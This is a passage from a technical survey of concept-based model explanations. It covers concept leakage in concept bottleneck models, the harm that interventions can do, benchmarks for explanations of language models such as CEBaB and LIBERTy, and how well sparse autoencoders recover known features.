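The first term penalises wrong concept scores, the second penalises wrong labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If shifting a concept score slightly raises the first term a little and lowers the second by more, training will shift it. A soft CBM allows such shifts because it passes on probabilities such as 0.4, whereas a hard CBM prevents them by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and training its label predictor on the annotated concepts instead of the scores.

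### One score that carries two facts

Suppose the label is 1 if a picture contains a circle, a star or both. Each shape appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other, and only the circle is on the list. From the circle alone, no model can label more than 75% of the pictures correctly, because half of the pictures without a circle contain a star. A soft CBM can nevertheless reach 100% with these scores, if its label predictor returns 1 for any score above 0.25:

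| Circle | Star | Correct label | Circle score | Predicted label | Label with the circle score set to its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The circle detector's score is above 0.5 exactly when there is a circle, so checking the detector will turn up no errors. But the score also encodes whether there is a star. A concept intervention replaces the score with the true value, 0 or 1, which removes the information about the star. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 75%, even though the detector had made no mistakes.

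In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in trained models. Their label was also 1 if either of two concepts was present, but both concepts were on the list. In a soft CBM with $\lambda=1$, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label. With $\lambda=0.01$, the scores were distributed more like the label than like the first concept. Leakage can therefore occur with a complete list if training puts too little weight on the concepts.

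### Measuring how much leaks

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. The uncertainty itself is the entropy $H$. For the annotated concept $c_i$, its predicted score $\hat c_i$ and the label $y$, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

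In the example, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true presence of a circle removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, or 38%, while the score removes all of it, so the CTL is 0.62. The interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Let $N(a,b)$ be the mutual information of $a$ and $b$ divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. Then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\{0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\}$$

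It is positive if two scores share more information with each other than the annotated concepts do. Both measures average over single concepts or pairs, so they can miss information that is present only in several scores combined. For example, if the star were encoded as the exclusive or of two scores, neither score alone would give any information about it, and both measures could be zero.

Both measures were close to zero for hard CBMs, which are designed so that they cannot leak. Parisini and colleagues then compared the measures with the accuracy that soft CBMs lose when all their concepts are set to the true values. The correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight test settings. Leakage can go undetected if only ordinary accuracy is measured. On one set of artificial images, two soft CBMs predicted nearly every concept and label correctly. When given the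 true concept values, one was as accurate as a label predictor trained on those values, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

To test incomplete lists, they removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets. A label predictor trained on the true values of the remaining concepts was 66% to 84% accurate, compared with nearly 100% on the full lists. They then trained soft CBMs with low, medium and high $\lambda$ on each dataset. The incomplete list led to more leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the increase was significant at low and medium $\lambda$. The leakage values appear only in charts, so it is difficult to say how much of the missing information passed through the scores.

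A larger $\lambda$ reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and when $\lambda$ was above about 10 the models often failed to learn the label well. Leakage can also come from a label predictor that is too simple. When the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts and the label predictor was linear, leakage increased in seven of nine combinations even though the list was complete. High leakage is therefore a reason to check both the list and the label predictor.

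### Robots with a known rule

Skirzyński and colleagues built their robot pictures, published at NeurIPS 2026, to separate such causes. There are 7,680 robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot gets a score from its body parts, where every part counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 otherwise:

$$\begin{aligned}s={}&6\,(\text{closed mouth}+\text{round body}+\text{round head}+\text{antennae}+\text{triangular ears})\\&+8\,(\text{pointy feet})-3\,(\text{knees})-2\,(\text{elbows})-16.5\end{aligned}$$

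A robot with score $s$ is a Glorp with probability $1/(1+e^{-4.2s})$. A robot with three of the first five features, flat feet, and no knees or elbows has a score of 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding elbows lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 11%. The shape of the hands has no effect.

The researchers trained models on five lists of concepts:

- **Oracle:** seven concepts from the rule, including pointy feet.
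- **Discovered:** twelve concepts that annotators might write down after looking at the training pictures. Instead of "pointy feet", this list has the six specific foot shapes that occur in training.
- **Machine-labelled:** the discovered concepts, but with labels from CLIP.
- **Written by a language model:** twelve concepts that the language model chose.
- **CLIP words:** twelve single words that CLIP ranked highest.

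The test pictures contain ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test robots have feet that did not appear in training. For these robots, all six foot concepts on the discovered list are false, whether the feet are pointy or flat. The oracle list is also incomplete, because it lacks elbows.

Since the rule is known, we can calculate how much these omissions lower the highest possible accuracy. If all robots are equally common, a model given every feature can reach 99% accuracy, and one given only the seven oracle concepts can reach 93%. With the discovered list, the limit is still 93% for robots with familiar feet but only 77% for the others, or about 87% overall.

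The standard CBM came close to these limits. After the researchers corrected every concept, it labeled 92.0% of robots correctly with the oracle list and 85.7% with the discovered list. With the discovered list, it labeled 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly and 92% of the rest. An ordinary network that goes straight from picture to label reached 88%, above the 87% limit. Better detectors therefore could not have closed the gap for a model that uses only these concepts, because it needed a concept for feet that also covers new shapes.

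The other three architectures can pass more information to the label predictor. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. ProbCBM uses a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together, using one shared encoding of the picture. These are the accuracies before and after correction of all concepts, averaged over ten training runs. In the last three rows, where the lists or their labels were produced automatically, the CBM column shows the label-free design from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* instead of the standard CBM:

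| List | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
| Language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
| CLIP words | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

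On the discovered list, none of the four outperformed the ordinary network. The researchers could trace each failure because they knew that the general concept of pointy feet was missing. The CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet did contain the foot shape, and a simple classifier trained on those vectors recovered it with 99% accuracy. But the CEM encoded the shape differently for familiar feet, so classifiers trained on robots with those feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The CEM's own label predictor also saw only familiar feet in training, so it couldn't learn the encoding for unfamiliar ones. In ProbCBM, the vectors for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical for concepts that the detector couldn't recognise, so correcting those concepts changed little. ECBM became 8 percentage points more accurate when the researchers retrained it without the concept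 part of its loss, which suggests that learning an incomplete list had made its encoding of the picture worse.

### Giving a model its own rounded answers

Corrections lowered the accuracy of nearly every model on the three automated lists. The label-free CBM fell to 53.6% with CLIP's labels, when guessing would give 50%. Either bad labels or leakage could explain the drop. To find out which, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the intervention using each model's own concept scores, rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, instead of the labels.

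This intervention rounds the model's own scores without correcting them. A score of 0.4, which already meant "absent", becomes 0. If accuracy falls, the model must have depended on the difference between 0.4 and 0. In the example with the circle and the star, rounding lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, exactly as much as inserting the true values does. On the automated lists, rounding also lowered accuracy by about as much as the corrections did. On the oracle and discovered lists, every architecture gained more from the true values than from rounding.

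Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models trained on automated lists rely on leakage. This is the most plausible explanation, but rounding also removes real uncertainty about the concepts. A detector that gives a blurred antenna 0.55 and a clear one 0.98 isn't leaking anything, and the difference can help a label predictor. CTL doesn't count this as leakage, because a score that depends only on the concept can't contain more information about the label than the concept does. A label predictor may also perform badly on rounded scores because it wasn't trained on them. Retraining it on rounded scores would show how much of the lost accuracy comes back.

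The CEM barely changed on the automated lists, but it may still have leakage. The procedure intervenes on a robot only if the correction is likely enough to change the predicted label, and only about 5% of the robots met that condition for the CEM. Parisini and colleagues also warn that good accuracy after interventions can't rule out leakage, especially in CEMs, where models with more leakage sometimes respond better to interventions.

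The result of an intervention test also depends on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model on the oracle and discovered concept lists. Both were right about roughly 80% of the concepts. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on knees, which needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers for knees alone, the gains swapped too.

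### Fifty attributes, chosen 210 times

Removing concepts makes a list both less complete and shorter. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, separated the two by keeping the length fixed. In October 2026 they reported an experiment with 210 candidate lists, each with 50 of the 312 attributes of the CUB bird photographs. For every list $C$ they estimated how much uncertainty about the species $Y$ remains once the true attributes are known:

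$$\Omega_C=\frac{\hat H(Y\mid C)}{\hat H(Y)}$$

The value is 0 if the attributes determine the species and 1 if they don't help at all. The researchers estimated it with a linear classifier, so attributes that matter only in combination count as uninformative. They sorted the lists into ten groups by this value, picked eight from each group, and trained three models with each list. The values for these 80 lists ranged from 0.60 to 0.86.

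All 240 models were hybrid CBMs, in which the label predictor receives the concept scores and an unnamed component, here 32 extra numbers computed from the photograph. An intervention changes the concept scores and leaves the extra numbers alone. Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting rise in the average loss:

$$\eta(S)=R_S-R_\varnothing$$

They measured this from the first corrected concept to the fiftieth, in 512 random orders of correction. The intermediate results matter because hardly anyone will check 50 attributes per bird, so most real interventions stop partway.

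With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. The second training method added a penalty for wrong labels after full correction. Full correction then lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still contained a harmful intermediate state, and the worst state raised the loss by 0.0054 on average. The third method added another penalty whenever correcting one more concept increased the loss. This reduced the average worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4%. All three methods had an accuracy of about 78%.

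Less complete lists were associated with more harm. When $\Omega_C$ was one standard deviation higher, the harm after full correction was 0.13 standard deviations higher, the worst partial harm was 0.08 higher and the share of harmful orders was 0.19 higher. These effects are modest, although Verghese and colleagues call the association strong. The less complete lists also tend to contain less informative attributes, so the lists differ in more than completeness. Even with the best list, 60% of the measured uncertainty remains.

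The harm was also small. A loss increase of 0.0198 lowers the probability the model gives the correct species by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 0.50 to 0.49. An order counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point, so the 91.2% of orders counted as harmful may include some that did very little harm.

### Is some leakage necessary?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, from June 2026, argues that a CBM with an incomplete concept list has to leak to be useful, because a model that uses only the listed concepts can't be accurate if they don't determine the label. With 22 CUB concepts, an independently trained CBM with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid CBM with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent model's.

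The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the photograph, $R$ the unnamed component, $C_i$ a true concept, $\hat C_i$ its score and $-i$ all the other concepts. For a hybrid CBM, the conditions are

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\qquad\qquad I(Y;\hat C_i\mid R,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The first, sufficiency, requires the unnamed component to contain everything in the photograph that helps predict the label and isn't already in the concepts. The second, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be in that concept's own score, where an intervention can change it. To encourage both, the paper recommends penalising wrong labels predicted after all the concepts have been corrected, as Verghese and colleagues later did in their second method. With this penalty, leaky models that had hardly responded to interventions became more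 accurate as their concepts were corrected.

Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions don't guarantee safe interventions. In their counterexample, the correct output is $C+bU$, where $C$ is the listed concept, $U$ is a missing one and both are 0 or 1. The unnamed component stores the exclusive or of the predicted concept and $U$. The label predictor recovers $U$ by taking the exclusive or of that stored value and the predicted concept.

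Suppose $b=2$ and a picture has $C=1$ and $U=1$, so the correct output is 3. If the detector wrongly predicts 0 for the concept, the unnamed component is 1. The label predictor correctly recovers $U=1$ and returns 0 + 2 = 2, for a squared error of 1. If someone then corrects the concept to 1, the unnamed component is still 1, so the label predictor wrongly recovers $U=0$ and returns 1, which raises the squared error to 4. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds as closely as desired if the detector is rarely wrong. A larger $b$ makes the harm as large as desired.

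The theorem contradicts the June paper less than it may seem to, because that paper already states that its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for useful interventions, which also depend on the label predictor. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who wrote the June paper, also co-authored the October study. Both papers accept that real lists are usually incomplete, that accuracy requires some leakage, and that training with corrected concepts helps.

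The June and October papers differ on whether that training is enough. The June paper relies on curves of average accuracy, which can rise overall even if some orders of correction include a harmful step. The October paper tests for such steps and finds them in most orders. Parisini and colleagues are stricter than either paper. They conclude that a task isn't suited to a concept-based model if even a complex label predictor can't do well on the true concepts and no further annotations are available.

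### Doubling the vocabulary

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested how adding concepts to avoid an incomplete list affects the stability of predictions. The researchers started with the 18 annotated concepts of RIVAL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, had a language model write 18 more, and compared lists of 18, 27 and 36 concepts. An image generator produced pictures, then produced them again with some of the concepts switched. The researchers counted how often the predictions changed for a post-hoc CBM, which is built on an already trained network, and for an ordinary classifier.

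With 18 concepts, hardly any predictions changed. With 27 concepts and the largest number of switches, 9.29% of the CBM's predictions changed, compared with 9.42% for the ordinary classifier. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%. Small continuous changes to the generator's input had almost no effect with any list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding concepts doesn't always make a CBM more robust, and suggest that redundant concepts may reduce the effect of some switches while correlated ones add instability.

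The ordinary classifier doesn't use the list, yet its rate also fell from 9.42% to 2.65%. A likely reason is that a different list changes what the generator switches, so the three tests aren't equally hard. Only the difference between the two classifiers within each test is informative, and it was less than half a percentage point. Even a stable prediction can have a wrong attribution. The added concepts were also relevant to the classes, so the experiment doesn't show how a CBM reacts to distractors.

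### Reading a bottleneck's weights as attributions

If the label predictor is linear, each concept has one weight per class. The weight states exactly how much the class score changes when the concept score rises by 1. A concept attribution should describe what happens when the concept itself changes. Let $x_+$ and $x_-$ be two versions of a picture, with and without a concept. The difference in the class score $f$ is

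$$f(x_+)-f(x_-)=\sum_j w_j\big[\hat c_j(x_+)-\hat c_j(x_-)\big]+\Delta_R$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the change that passes through an unnamed component, if the model has one. This difference equals the concept's own weight only if its score rises from 0 to 1, all the other scores stay the same and $\Delta_R$ is zero.

Leakage breaks the second requirement. In the circle and star example, adding a star raises the circle score by 0.3. The list of weights has only one entry, for the circle, although the predicted label depends just as much on the star.

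Even without leakage, a weight describes only the model it belongs to. If the dog classifier's list has "mountain" but not "snow", a hard CBM learns to use "mountain" as a substitute, through the same omitted-variable bias that affects a surrogate. The hard CBM's weight is correct because the model does use its mountain score, whereas the same weight in a surrogate would be an error because the model being explained doesn't use mountains. The hard CBM's weight still doesn't show that mountains are what matters in the data, or that the detector responds to mountains rather than the snow on them.

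An unnamed component can make the largest weights look more important than they are. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* compared the five largest weights per class in its hybrid CBM, which was trained with a penalty, with those in a low-leakage model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two low-leakage models trained with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage model. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the hybrid trained with the penalty and the low-leakage model use the concepts in similar ways.

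But the top five weights leave out most of the 500 unnamed numbers, whose combined effect can be large. Suppose five independent concepts each have a weight of 2 and each appear in half of the photographs. Their combined contribution to the class score has a standard deviation of 2.2. So does the combined contribution of 500 independent unnamed numbers, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1. All five of the largest weights would belong to named concepts, yet half of the score's variance would come from the unnamed component. The hybrid's lead of 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that its predictions depend heavily on its unnamed component.

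Accuracy after interventions doesn't show whether the weights are correct attributions. Knees count against "Glorp" in the robot rule, and the CBM learned a negative weight for them. But the pictures had such low resolution that the knee detector was no better than chance. Adding knees to a picture should hardly change the prediction, so their attribution for the whole model should be close to zero. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained a version that didn't allow a negative weight for knees, which set the weight to exactly zero. This version was more accurate before interventions, and its weight better describes how knees in a picture affect the prediction. But it gained only 1 to 2 percentage points from correcting every concept, while the original gained about 8.

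A model's weights can also be accurate when interventions don't help it. For example, a hard CBM with perfect detectors gains nothing from interventions because it has no concept errors to correct. To test the attributions directly, an experimenter has to change the picture. With the robot generator, they could draw the same robot with flat feet and then with pointy feet, and record every concept score and the output. If the score for antennae changes along with the feet, the weight for antennae includes some of the effect of the feet.

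## Can these tests be run on language models?

A generator can redraw a robot with different feet without changing the rest of the picture, but a text doesn't have separate parts like these. To turn bad service into good service in a restaurant review, a writer has to replace the rude waiter, the complaint about the tip and perhaps a sarcastic last line. Deleting those passages is a different change, because the review then no longer mentions service. Concepts in a text also depend on each other. If a job applicant's degree becomes a doctorate, the years of work experience may have to change too.

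### Reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, paid online workers made these changes. They rewrote 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. The originals and edits came to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

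When two versions of a review differ in one aspect, the difference between the model's outputs is the reference effect for that text. For a BERT model that predicts the star rating, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the workers' ratings rose by 1.84. For service, the model's rating rose by 1.42 stars but the workers' rose by only 0.98. The workers' ratings therefore can't be used as the correct answers when testing an explanation of the model.

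The study compared TCAV, ConceptSHAP and several other methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review, the baseline finds another review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline did best overall, and only two other methods reached the top score on any of the three measures. However, the comparison favors the baseline, because it is given the change it has to predict and uses detectors for all four aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP have neither advantage.

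The edits are an imperfect ground truth. Workers often had to rewrite much of a review, so part of the change in the output may come from the new wording. Nobody can know what the same diner would have written after a better meal, and another worker would have produced a different version.

### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the human editor with a process they specify completely. It starts with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each concept depends on other concepts and on random noise. For job applications, every concept has a few levels, numbered from 0. With $G$, $R$ and $A$ for gender, race and age group, the equations for education $E$, socioeconomic status $S$, work experience $W$, volunteering $V$, certificates $C$ and the quality label $Q$ are

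$$\begin{aligned}
E&=[0.4(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E] & S&=[0.45E+0.25A+\varepsilon_S]\\
W&=[0.5A+0.3E+\varepsilon_W] & V&=[0.2E+0.3S+\varepsilon_V]\\
C&=[0.15(E+W)+\varepsilon_C] & Q&=[0.3(E+V+C+W)+\varepsilon_Q]
\end{aligned}$$

where the brackets mean rounding to the nearest available level. Toker and colleagues don't claim that these equations describe real hiring.

The program draws the noise and computes the concepts. It also draws a persona, such as a marketing specialist with a family anecdote, and a template taken from a real personal statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes the statement, with settings fixed so that the same instructions should always give the same text. To create the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, the persona and the template, sets one concept to a new value, and recomputes every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the statement again.

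Take an applicant with $R=2$, $A=1$ and $G=0$, and suppose the noise terms are 0.2 for work experience, 0.25 for socioeconomic status, −0.35 for volunteering, and zero for certificates and quality. Changing her education from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate has these consequences:

| Concept | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Education | bachelor's degree | doctorate |
| Work experience | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
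| Socioeconomic status | medium | high |
| Volunteering | no | yes |
| Certificates | no | yes |
| Quality label | potential hire | recommended |

Gender, race and age stay the same because education doesn't influence them. The difference between a model's outputs for the two statements is the reference effect of education for this applicant. Averaging this difference over many applicants gives the effect for the population.

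This is a total effect, which includes everything that changes as a consequence. Because race influences education, race can have a large reference effect even on a model that relies only on education. By the definition used for the dog classifier, such a model doesn't use race. To test for this narrower kind of use, an experimenter would have to set race to a new value and hold all the other concepts at their original values, which the equations also permit.

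The process controls the concepts better than the wording. Human annotators could find 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the job applications. In one published pair, the applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams, which the original did not. A model may respond to that addition. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process, so by their definition this response counts as part of the effect of socioeconomic background.

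### How the explanation methods did

LIBERTy has two more datasets. In one, a nurse answers questions from a human resources officer, and the model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. In the other, patients describe symptoms in a forum post, and the model predicts the disease. Each dataset has 1,500 texts for the explained models, 500 for the explanation methods, and between 932 and 1,317 pairs for evaluation. Toker and colleagues explained three models they had trained on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) and two they had only given instructions (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o).

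They used two scores. The error distance averages three measures of how far an explanation is from the reference effect, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness checks whether the explanation correctly orders the effects of two concept changes on the probability of each class, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
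| Matching with a language model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (*CEBaB*'s baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untrained version of the task model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

"Untrained" here means the model had general training but none on the task. The best method finds similar texts with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label. The method's error distance was 0.16 when the model it explained was also a trained DeBERTa, and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. The method's lead therefore depends partly on how closely the explainer resembles the model it explains.

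ConceptSHAP gives one ranking for the whole population, so Toker and colleagues scored it separately, using TCAV's concept vectors and only the three trained models. It ordered 44%, 33% and 45% of the concept pairs correctly in the three datasets, whereas a random order would get half right. The best of the matching methods got between 78% and 88% over all five models.

Counterfactuals written by a language model had outperformed matching in earlier work on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to *CEBaB* rewarding methods that imitate human editors. That is plausible, but the benchmarks also define counterfactuals differently. *CEBaB*'s workers held the other aspects fixed, whereas a LIBERTy counterfactual follows equations that Gemini had no access to.

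### Hiding a concept from the explainer, or adding one

The job applications would make a good test of a faulty list. The experimenter can hide education by removing it from the explainer's list and training labels while leaving the texts and the explained model unchanged. The reference effects of the other concepts stay the same, so any change in their scores is due to the list.

Suppose a model's score follows the rule for the quality label before rounding, $0.3(E+V+C+W)$, and we want the effect of raising work experience from level 1 to level 2 for the applicant in the table. Given her noise terms, this change doesn't affect her certificates, so the correct effect is 0.3. If education is on the list, the matching baseline compares her with someone who has the same degree, and its estimate is also 0.3. If education is missing from the list, the baseline might match her with an experienced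 applicant who has a doctorate, and the estimate becomes $0.3\times5-0.3\times2=0.9$. This error would be common, because education increases work experience in these equations.

Matching texts by overall similarity would pass this test automatically, as basic TCAV does, because it uses only one concept's label at a time.

A concept with no effect is just as easy to add. The experimenter could draw "plays chess" at random and have GPT-4o mention it in the text. The rule doesn't use chess, but a trained model might, so the experimenter has to measure its effect with pairs. For a correlated distractor, the equations could include "owns a home", which depends on age and socioeconomic status, without passing it to GPT-4o. Changing home ownership then leaves the text unchanged, so its effect on every model is zero. An explainer that detects home ownership from signs of wealth may still give it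 a high score.

Toker and colleagues ran neither test, so it is unknown how the methods would perform. Their closest experiment compared four prompts for Gemini. The prompt that named only the concept to be changed had an error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. The prompt that listed all the concepts did best, with 0.54 and 0.58. The longer list may explain the difference, but so may the first prompt's instruction to keep everything else unchanged, which is wrong for a total effect. Toker and colleagues used a third prompt in their main experiments, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, so the table above may slightly underrate this method.

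### When the list is learned

Nobody writes the concept set of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a dictionary of directions. It approximates a vector $a$ as

$$a\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{L} f_j\,w_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $w_j$ are the $L$ dictionary entries and the $f_j$ are their activations. Training rewards a close approximation and keeps most activations at zero. People or language models then name each entry after the texts that activate it most. The analyst no longer chooses the concepts but still chooses $L$, and the right number is unknown.

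Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary merges concepts when it has fewer entries than the model has true features (the directions the model uses to represent concepts) and those features are correlated. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models.

In a simplified example, a dictionary has one entry to represent two perpendicular features, "hospital" with variance 1 and "nurse" with variance 0.5, whose correlation is 0.5. If we ignore sparsity, the single direction that best rebuilds the vectors is 0.89 times "hospital" plus 0.46 times "nurse". An analyst would probably name this entry "hospital". If the model's output depends only on "nurse", a step along the entry raises the output by 0.46, so "hospital" gets importance that belongs to a concept missing from the dictionary. Without the correlation, the entry would be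 purely "hospital" and its score would be zero.

A dictionary that is too large can split concepts. Suppose "hospital" and "nurse" are both present with a strength of 1, and training penalises the sum of the activations. The penalty is 2 if the autoencoder uses a separate entry for each, but only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ if it uses a single entry for "hospital with nurse". An autoencoder with spare entries can therefore reduce the penalty by learning "hospital with nurse" and "hospital without nurse". Each entry then gets only part of the importance of "hospital", just as powder, slush and ice each get only part of the importance of snow when a list separates them.

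### Do autoencoders recover features that are known to exist?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the true quality of a dictionary can be computed only on synthetic models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such a model in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once. Many form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and some are correlated in other ways. The researchers trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries on 200 million vectors.

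Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each entry as a detector for the true feature it matched best. Matryoshka, the best of five designs, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect them. Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the vectors most accurately but detected features poorly. Stronger correlations between features generally improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection, as we would expect if entries merge correlated features.

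The score of 0.88 is an average over the entries. The average would be 1 if every entry perfectly matched a different feature, even though 12,288 of the 16,384 features would have no entry of their own. The score therefore measures how clean the learned concepts are, not how much of the full set they cover.

A dictionary of the right size can also fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features and 3,200 dictionary entries, and gave the autoencoders the average number of active features. Three designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Good reconstruction is therefore no better evidence that the concepts are right than a high completeness score is.

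The number of features active at the same time may explain some of the differences between studies:

| Experiment | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | nearly all recovered by a new algorithm |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | almost none with three designs, nearly all with TopK in one version |
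| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | about 34 | best average F1 of 0.88 |

The first two experiments both have 32 features per dimension, but in the first, far fewer are active at once and the features are independent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes from theory and synthetic data that full recovery generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse. However, the two experiments also use different algorithms and measures, and TopK's success with 20 active features shows that sparsity isn't the only factor.

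Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only dictionaries that were too small, and *Sanity Checks* used one of the correct size, so neither experiment measures splitting. Both experiments also evaluate the dictionary, not the importance scores computed from it. To test the scores with the same synthetic vectors, an experimenter could define an output that depends on a few known features, train dictionaries with half the correct number of entries, the correct number, and twice that number, and compare each entry's score with the known weights.

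### Changing the representation instead of the text

Rewriting a text is unnecessary if the experimenter changes the model's internal vector directly. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define the faithfulness of a concept as the average change in the output after such a perturbation. For a concept with vector $v$, they either take a tiny step along $v$, as TCAV does, or remove the concept from the representation $h$ with the smallest possible change:

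$$h'=h-\frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

Li and colleagues then compared the outputs by the training loss, the whole distribution over possible next words, the logit of the correct word, or the logit of the predicted word. This gave eight combinations, one of which was too slow to compute. They checked whether the other seven gave consistent results when repeated and across subsets of the data, though consistency alone doesn't show that a measure is correct. They dropped the combination of a tiny step and the training loss as unreliable.

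For a linear output, removing a concept has the same advantage over using a surrogate as splitting the output into named concepts and a residual. A proxy scores zero unless its vector points partly towards something the model uses.

LIBERTy includes a method of this kind, LEACE, which removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. On the forum posts, with the three trained models, LEACE had an average error distance of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46. The best matching method scored 0.29 and 0.79 on the same models. Part of the gap arises because the reference counterfactuals can change more than one symptom. In LIBERTy's equations, sensitivity to light can cause headaches, so a counterfactual without that sensitivity may also have a milder headache, whereas LEACE erases only the sensitivity.

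These measures score only the concepts on the list. If every listed concept has a low score, the relevant one may be missing, or the listed ones may substitute for each other. Removing all the listed concepts together helps distinguish these cases. If the output still hardly changes, the model is probably using something outside the listed concepts' directions.

An experimenter could also use *CEBaB*'s pairs to test a suspected omission from the list. Suppose the list contains food, service and ambiance but not noise. The experimenter removes the three listed concepts from the representation, then runs the model on pairs of reviews edited to differ only in noise. If the outputs still differ, the model is probably responding to noise, although the workers' other changes in wording could also contribute. If not, the model may not use noise, or the three concepts' vectors may overlap so much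 with the vector for noise that removing them removed it too.
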